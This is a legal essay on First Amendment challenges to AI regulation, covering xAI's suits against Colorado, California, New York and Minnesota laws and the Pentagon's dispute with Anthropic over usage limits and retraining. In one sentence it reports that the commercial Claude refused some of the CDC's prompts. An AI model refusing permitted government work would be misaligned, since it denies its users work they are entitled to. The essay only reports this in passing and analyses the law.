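xAI says that personnel departments can use Grok to screen and summarize résumés. A résumé summary is customized, and it consists of words, but Dale Carpenter's test also requires it to be the vendor's own expression. Here the employer asks for it, the facts come from the applicant, and nobody at xAI knows that either of them exists. Even CDT and EFF would probably class it with the polite email to a noisy neighbor, as the user's expression.

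The message is also hard to identify. Suppose Grok ranks equally qualified applicants lower when they have names common among Black Americans. xAI presumably does not want to express that preference, so an order to correct the rankings would not override anything the company meant to say.

The company's objection makes more sense when an accurate summary leads to unequal results. Grok might mention employment gaps, which could count against more women than men. If xAI had to make Grok mention those gaps less often, the company could fairly say that the state was making it leave out a relevant fact. But the law covered only "unlawful" impacts, and existing discrimination law often lets employers use criteria they can justify as necessary for the job.

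Colorado agreed to stipulations that spared Smith these arguments, but it has no reason to do the same for xAI. Without stipulations, xAI would need evidence of which outputs the law would change and which of the company's editorial choices shaped those outputs. Yet it calls the details of how Grok is designed and works "irrelevant to this lawsuit". In a separate case over a California law, a judge had already criticized the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about AI development, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

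The complaint also describes Grok as guided only by evidence and reason, which doesn't fit well with the basketball example, where a developer's dislike of a team changes the answer. xAI responds that a commitment to "maximally truth-seeking" AI is itself a philosophy, which its competitors don't share. A newspaper that aims for objectivity still makes editorial choices, so this is a fair reply for Grok's answers about politics, but it is much weaker for a list of a candidate's previous jobs.

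### The diversity exemption

xAI calls the exemption "textbook viewpoint discrimination". A company could use AI to bring more women into a pool of applicants for the sake of diversity, while using it to keep them out could be unlawful. Colorado plainly preferred one of these to the other.

A law is viewpoint-based only if it favors one side's speech. The exemption depended instead on what a business did with an AI system and why. A business could still use Grok to write an attack on diversity programs, and praising them gave it no legal advantage. Laws against discrimination always treat some conduct as worse than other conduct.

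The exemption would weaken Colorado's defense more if a court had already accepted that the regulated outputs were xAI's speech, because the law would then allow some speech and prohibit other speech depending on the group it favored. But xAI can't use the exemption to show that the law regulates its speech.

Inserra (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, sides with xAI on both points in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression*. He compares a developer's choices to those of a newspaper's editorial board. He also relies on *Chiles*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that Colorado could not apply its ban on conversion therapy to a Christian counselor. Gorsuch wrote that the law suppressed speech based on viewpoint, and Kagan, concurring, said it did not matter which side the state preferred.

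*Chiles* makes it harder for a state to avoid the First Amendment by calling speech a professional service. But the counselor was speaking to her own clients, and Colorado had forbidden her to say certain things to them. The AI law did not prohibit Grok from making any particular statement.

Inserra argues, more practically, that developers cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so they will make it avoid lawful speech to be safe. He adds that conservative states could pass laws with the opposite preferences. The first point resembles the worry that the Los Angeles bookseller would stock fewer books, and it could persuade a court to limit such laws even if a model's outputs are not the developer's own message. But it supports users' right to hear rather than a claim by xAI under *303 Creative*. It also applies less to a narrower law. Inserra criticizes Texas's AI law but notes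 that it limits punishment to cases with some intent to discriminate.

### The federal government joins the suit

The Trump administration objected to Colorado's law before xAI sued. In a December 2025 executive order, it named the law, said it might force models "to produce false results", and created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

On 24 April 2026 the Justice Department asked to join xAI's case, and the judge agreed the same day. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* quotes the department's complaint, which says the law would pressure businesses to monitor results by demographic group and adjust their systems until the disparities disappeared. The department argues that this is itself discrimination and violates equal protection. It could join as of right because federal civil-rights law lets it intervene in equal-protection cases. If the court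 struck down the law on this ground, it would not have to decide whether Grok's outputs are speech.

Colorado had already repealed its ban on algorithmic discrimination by July 2026, but the Trump administration was still citing it that month in a proposal aimed at state AI laws (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

### A case on hold

All sides soon agreed to wait, and on 27 April the court barred the attorney general, Philip Weiser, from starting any enforcement or investigation under SB 24-205 or any law that replaced it in the same legislative session. The ban covers violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction, which would block the law while the case continues. xAI has 28 days from the adoption of final rules to request that injunction and, if necessary, amend its complaint.

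Colorado replaced the law on 14 May with SB 26-189, which requires compliance from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026) reports that the attorney general scheduled a hearing on the new rules for 26 October. In mid-November, the docket reproduced by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse still showed no request for an injunction.

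xAI's next complaint may therefore look quite different. In March a working group convened by Polis had proposed to drop the duty to reduce algorithmic discrimination and keep narrower disclosures. Insofar as the replacement follows that plan, xAI will have little left to call a forced change in Grok's outputs, and will mostly have to argue about disclosure.

xAI is challenging a Minnesota law that more plainly concerns outputs. The law bans AI "nudification", the generation of realistic intimate body parts that were not in the original image, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that xAI sued five days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, calling it an overbroad, content-based restriction. In September the court refused a preliminary injunction, mainly because the company had waited nearly three months and had not shown irreparable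 harm. xAI has appealed. The law bans certain output but does not prescribe any message, so the usual law on censorship fits the dispute better than *303 Creative* does.

### Required statements of fact

Governments often require companies to publish facts, such as calorie counts and countries of origin. When a state requires a developer to publish something about its model, the words are clearly the developer's, so the dispute is over how much justification the state must offer.

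The most lenient rule comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). A lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, and the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to add that they might owe court costs. Under *Zauderer*, a state can require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information in commercial speech if the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) states that most disclosure laws survive when courts apply this rule. If the speech is commercial but *Zauderer* does not apply, courts use the *Central Hudson* test, a form of intermediate scrutiny. If the speech is not commercial, the state usually faces strict scrutiny.

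Courts have become less willing to apply *Zauderer* since 2018, when the Supreme Court held that it did not cover notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centers, because abortion is a controversial topic. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, later let a city require warnings about cell-phone radiation. But courts have struck down requirements for cancer warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate and acrylamide, a chemical found in some foods, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

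This trend helps xAI's challenge to Colorado's original reporting duties. To describe how it managed the risk of algorithmic discrimination, the company would have had to adopt the state's definition of discrimination, including the diversity exemption. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to measure fairness, and xAI says that choosing among them means taking sides. The Ninth Circuit accepted a similar argument when it blocked a California law requiring online services to assess their risks to children. That ruling does not bind Colorado, which is in a different circuit, but xAI's objection to the reporting duties is still stronger than its claim about résumé summaries. Sokhansanj and Arnold therefore advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments.

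### California's training-data law

Assembly Bill 2013 comes closer to that advice. It requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data used to train their models, including its sources, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued California over the law, and on 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning.

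xAI argued that California was trying to influence its models' answers indirectly, by exposing data that the state considered biased. Bernal found nothing in the law to suggest that. The language about bias came from a labor federation that supported the bill. He thought the summaries were probably commercial speech, because they would help people choose between models, for example by showing whether a model had trained on medical data.

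But Bernal did not apply *Zauderer*, because the Supreme Court had rarely used it outside misleading advertising. Under the stricter *Central Hudson* test, he found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to. With more evidence, the company might prove that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that the law requires more than necessary. California won, but the ruling leaves similar laws open to challenge.

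The company, now called SpaceXAI, appealed. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later. In a brief, S.T.O.P., an anti-surveillance group, and others compared the summaries to an ingredient label and argued that they easily satisfy *Zauderer*. The comparison works for the size and sources of a dataset, but xAI also complains that the summaries would reveal trade secrets, and an ingredient label does not normally reveal what a manufacturer regards as trade secrets. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts fear a broad ruling for the company could undo other transparency laws.

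### New York's social-media reports

Musk's social-media company, X, brought a similar challenge to New York's Stop Hiding Hate Act, which requires large platforms to report how they handle hate speech, extremism, disinformation and other kinds of content. Judge John Cronan dismissed the challenge on 26 August 2026. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026), he said that "the First Amendment poses no obstacle" and that the law only required companies "to speak truthfully about their offerings". Stempel's *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Elon Musk's X challenging New York hate speech* (2026) reports that Cronan described the required information as "purely factual and uncontroversial", a phrase from *Zauderer*.

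In 2024 the Ninth Circuit had taken the opposite view of a California law that also required platforms to report on categories chosen by the state. The court thought that making a company discuss how it treats hate speech or misinformation drew the company into a political argument. Cronan's approach seems better where a platform only has to describe a policy it already has. The Ninth Circuit's concern is more serious where a company has to start sorting speech into the state's categories, as many AI developers would under a law like Colorado's.

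### Telling users that they are talking to AI

SB 24-205 also required companies to tell people when they were interacting with an AI system. xAI notes that this requirement appeared to cover all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Its main objection to the notice is that it reaches conversations outside Colorado, and it focuses its compelled-speech claims on the reports about discrimination.

That is probably a sensible choice. The notice is short, true and politically neutral. It gives customers basic information about the product they are using, so it should qualify under *Zauderer* unless courts limit that rule to misleading advertising. Even then, the state could argue that a chatbot that passes for a person is misleading. A notice warning that chatbots damage users' mental health would be much harder to defend while researchers disagree about whether they do.

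## Can the government make a developer retrain a model against its stated values?

Colorado and California wrote rules for every developer, whereas the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, tried in early 2026 to change the terms of one supplier, Anthropic, and blacklisted it when it refused. Anthropic won in one federal court and lost in another. Both cases were mainly about retaliation, and neither court appears to have ruled on compelled speech. Doğa Özden, then a law student at Cornell, argued that Anthropic also had a claim under *303 Creative*. His argument is strongest against a direct order to retrain a model, but there is no sign that the Department gave one, and the government has much more freedom when it is only choosing what to buy.

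### The two refused uses

The military had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and later used Claude Gov, a version built for national-security work. Anthropic's terms barred using its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick targets and attack them without human intervention. In a January 2026 memo, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that all the Department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He also asked for models "free from usage policy constraints", as quoted in *When the Court Said Orwellian*.

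Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. In its complaint against the government, the company says it has never tested Claude for either use and does not trust it to wage autonomous war safely. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The Act is a Cold War law on industrial production for national defense.

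Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. He then formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for cases where an adversary might sabotage military systems.

### Two courts, two results

Anthropic sued on 9 March, arguing that the government had punished it for expressing its views on AI safety. It had to file two cases because Hegseth had relied on two procurement statutes, one of which requires challenges to be filed directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

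The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco. She blocked the measures in March and ruled for Anthropic without a trial on 27 August, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In the Department's four-page risk analysis, Under Secretary Emil Michael complained of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he emailed the company that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make a public example of a critic.

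The judge protected Anthropic's statements about its two restrictions. She did not decide whether the restrictions themselves were speech, and in a footnote she left open Anthropic's claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. EFF, which supported the company, acknowledges in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that she did not decide whether the restrictions were speech.

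On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold the Department's exclusion of Claude from its supply chain. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as concluding that the Department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority found no constitutional violation, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over the statute's definition of a supply chain risk. Anthropic's First Amendment argument in that court was also about retaliation.

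The two rulings concern different measures, so they conflict less than they seem to. Lin blocked the government-wide ban, the contractor boycott and the designation under one statute, while the D.C. Circuit upheld a narrower exclusion under the other. When Lin ruled in August, the government's appeal against her March order was on hold until the D.C. Circuit decided. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still pending in mid-November.

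### Özden's argument

*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden's March 2026 post on the blog Dorf on Law, begins with how Anthropic trains Claude. Employees write a "constitution", a long statement of the values and character they want the model to have. Claude uses it to generate example conversations and rank possible answers, and Anthropic trains the model on the results.

Özden argues that Anthropic's staff express their values when they write the constitution and again when they train the model, because they have to judge whether it refuses too many requests and when to stop training before it becomes preachy. Claude's outputs may also be expression, but he does not rely on them because whose speech they are is unresolved, and the answer could affect liability for defamation. He treats the weights as the finished work and compares them to Lorie Smith's websites. In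 his view, making Anthropic rewrite the constitution and train a model on the new version would compel the company to create a work expressing values it rejects.

The first level is the easiest to accept. If the government made Amanda Askell, the philosopher who was the constitution's main author, write a defense of mass surveillance, that would be compelled speech in the ordinary sense. But officials could avoid this by supplying their own text or telling Anthropic to delete a passage. Özden would then have to rely on the training and the weights, where his comparison with Smith is weaker. A browser turns a website's code into words and pictures for the wedding guests, but nobody reads a model's weights that way. Any values the weights contain reach an audience through the model's outputs, the level Özden wanted to leave aside.

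He could reply that the harm occurs when someone is forced to create the work, so a playwright made to write a play she finds repugnant has a complaint even if no theater ever stages it. That is a reasonable answer, but a play is clearly expression, and no court has said that model weights are.

A similar question arose in 2016, when the FBI obtained an order requiring Apple to write software that would help unlock a gunman's iPhone. Apple objected that being made to write code was compelled speech. The FBI found another way into the phone and dropped the matter before the court ruled on the objection.

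### If the government runs the model itself

Five groups, including FIRE, EFF and the Cato Institute, came closer to Özden's argument than Anthropic did. In *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), filed in Lin's court in June, they argue that making Claude express ideas Anthropic rejects is "classic compelled speech". They rely on *Barnette*, the flag-salute case, and on Claude's outputs. Özden was responding to an earlier version of the brief, from March. In the June brief, the groups also claim protection for Anthropic's design choices, and they quote the scholar Gilad Abiri's suggestion that requiring companies to train models on prescribed principles could be compelled speech. Their position is therefore closer to Özden's than his post suggests.

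The two theories still lead to different results if the government takes the weights. Suppose it used the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic train a model without the two limits and hand it over, and the military then ran the model on its own computers. Özden says the outputs would no longer be Anthropic's speech, because Anthropic would not be deploying the model. Under a theory based on outputs, the company might then have no speech of its own to defend. Özden's own theory would still apply, since Anthropic's employees would have had to write the new constitution and carry out the training.

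The scenario is close to current practice. Lin found that Anthropic already does little more than deliver Claude Gov. Once the model is in use, the company cannot see the Department's prompts, change the model or shut it down.

However, Özden's theory also has a gap. If the government seized the existing weights and had its own engineers retrain them, nobody at Anthropic would have to create anything. The company might have a claim for the loss of its property, but it would be hard to say the government had made it speak.

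### Did the Department ask for retraining?

Evidence from court suggests that Anthropic could have met the Pentagon's demand by deleting two clauses from its usage policy. Özden, writing before that evidence came out, says that Anthropic could have done so only by rewriting Claude's constitution. But the two restrictions were in the usage policy, which Lin described as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Letting a customer use a product for more purposes is not usually a form of expression, even when the supplier has strong moral reasons for refusing.

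Özden had reason to suspect more. Michael had complained publicly about Claude's constitution, and Özden inferred that Claude Gov would still refuse some orders whatever the contract allowed. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had found that the commercial version of Claude refused some of its prompts. But Lin's account of the negotiations describes a dispute over permitted uses, with no demand for different training.

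FIRE and the other groups have a similar problem. They treat Hegseth's word "patriotic" as a demand about Claude's values, but he was threatening to buy from another supplier and used the word to describe the replacement he wanted, "a better and more patriotic service".

The threat to use the Defense Production Act was closer to real compulsion, because Anthropic could not have avoided it by giving up the contract. If Hegseth had used the Act to demand a retrained model, Özden's argument would have fit the facts much better.

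### Killer robots and patriotic chatbots

Özden tests his theory on two imaginary laws from 2036. In the first, a company called Murderbot sells robot bodyguards whose constitution sometimes permits deadly force. The robots kill innocent people by mistake, so legislators forbid anyone to "knowingly train a civilian AI to kill people". If training is protected expression, this law faces strict scrutiny, which Özden admits seems harsh.

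Özden suggests that legislators write "No civilian robot shall kill a person" instead. The company could then comply by adding a hardware lock or a software filter, without changing the constitution. This is good advice for legislators, but it also shows how much his theory would limit them. Murderbot's lawyers could cite the new wording as a less restrictive way to save the same lives, and under strict scrutiny that could be enough to defeat the original. The original would be at greater risk if courts read *303 Creative* as a flat ban on compelled speech, though Özden assumes that the Court meant to apply strict scrutiny.

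Özden's second hypothetical law, the Patriotic AI Act, would require every model deployed in the United States to support the current administration's policies, express confidence in the president and steer users away from criticism. He fears that without protection for training, the government could make every model produce propaganda. He concludes that strict scrutiny may be harsh but having no protection would be worse.

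That contrast leaves out other defenses. The Patriotic AI Act would change what companies' own chatbots tell the public, so FIRE's argument from outputs would apply. Users could also invoke their right as listeners, because the government would be keeping criticism from them. A court could strike down the Act on either ground and still let legislators forbid training robots to kill. Özden's theory adds the most when the government wants to run a propaganda model itself and needs a company's staff to build it.

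### Training that controls actions

A model's weights can also control a weapon. FIRE and the other groups say the Pentagon might, for example, force Claude to read intelligence reports, choose targets and launch missiles without human intervention. Anthropic may have excellent reasons to refuse, but the example fits a free-speech claim poorly. Launching a missile is an act, and the First Amendment would not protect the company if it launched one voluntarily.

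Courts have already dealt with ordinary software that combines speech and function. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, because programmers could read it. The court still upheld an order against posting the program online, applying intermediate scrutiny because the order targeted what the code did. By the same reasoning, a court could protect Anthropic's constitution as a text and still uphold a rule about how a trained model controls weapons.

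Özden accepts part of this. If a law is neutral on its face and a company can comply only by retraining its model, he expects courts to apply the intermediate scrutiny of *O'Brien*, the draft-card case. A law with a sound safety reason would often pass that test. One example might be a rule against helping users make biological weapons, if it covered models whose weights anyone can download, since people can run those models without the developer's filters. But a court could also call that rule content-based, because it depends on what the model tells people.

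Özden is too confident that courts will apply only the most lenient review to transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which requires safety disclosures. In the same month he was writing, Judge Bernal applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test to California's training-data law.

### The government as a customer

Anthropic's complaint says that the government need not use its products. Lin agreed, writing in March that the Department "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). If the Department had simply let the contract lapse because it wanted fewer restrictions, a claim under *303 Creative* would almost certainly have failed.

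Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief on the government's side, thinks Lin still gave the government too little discretion as a buyer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he points to the uncertainty commanders face when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth's announcement should also stop a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

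The Supreme Court has drawn a similar line for public money. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it allowed the government to bar federally funded family-planning projects from counseling patients about abortion, since their staff could still do so outside the project. But in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), it struck down a rule that groups receiving federal money to fight HIV abroad must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule governed what the groups professed beyond the work the government was paying for. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026) cited the 2013 case in support of Anthropic, arguing that the government had imposed conditions outside the relevant contract.

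Under these cases, the Department could probably specify how a model built for it should behave. Claude Gov is such a model, and a customer that commissions a model can fairly say it should carry the customer's message. Without a stipulation like Colorado's, Anthropic would have to prove that the model expressed Anthropic's views too, even though it runs on classified networks and the public never sees it. Anthropic would still be free to turn down the job, as Smith wanted to be. The government would have a much weaker case if it made the contract conditional on changes to the Claude sold to everyone else.

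Government contractors also keep some protection for their speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Court held that a Kansas county could not end a trash hauler's contract because he had criticized its commissioners, unless the county's interests as a contracting party outweighed his right to speak. Lin thought this balancing test did not apply to measures as broad as Hegseth's, and that the government would lose under it anyway. But *Umbehr*'s protection for a supplier's opinions does not require an agency to accept a product that fails to meet its needs.

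Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, tries more directly to influence models' values through purchasing. It requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as a dogma to avoid. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets vendors disclose such judgments through system prompts or other documents, so compliance may not always require retraining.

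Because the order covers only what agencies buy, it looks more like the rule in *Rust* than the one the Court struck down in 2013. It is vulnerable because it names a dogma from only one side of politics. A court might well find a state law viewpoint-based if it required the same of every chatbot on the market, but the government has more freedom when it chooses what to buy. A developer could sell the government a separate version, or give the same model different standing instructions, and leave its public product unchanged. If an agency insisted that the public model change too, the developer could rely on the 2013 decision without proving that weights are speech, provided a court accepted that the public model expressed the developer's views.
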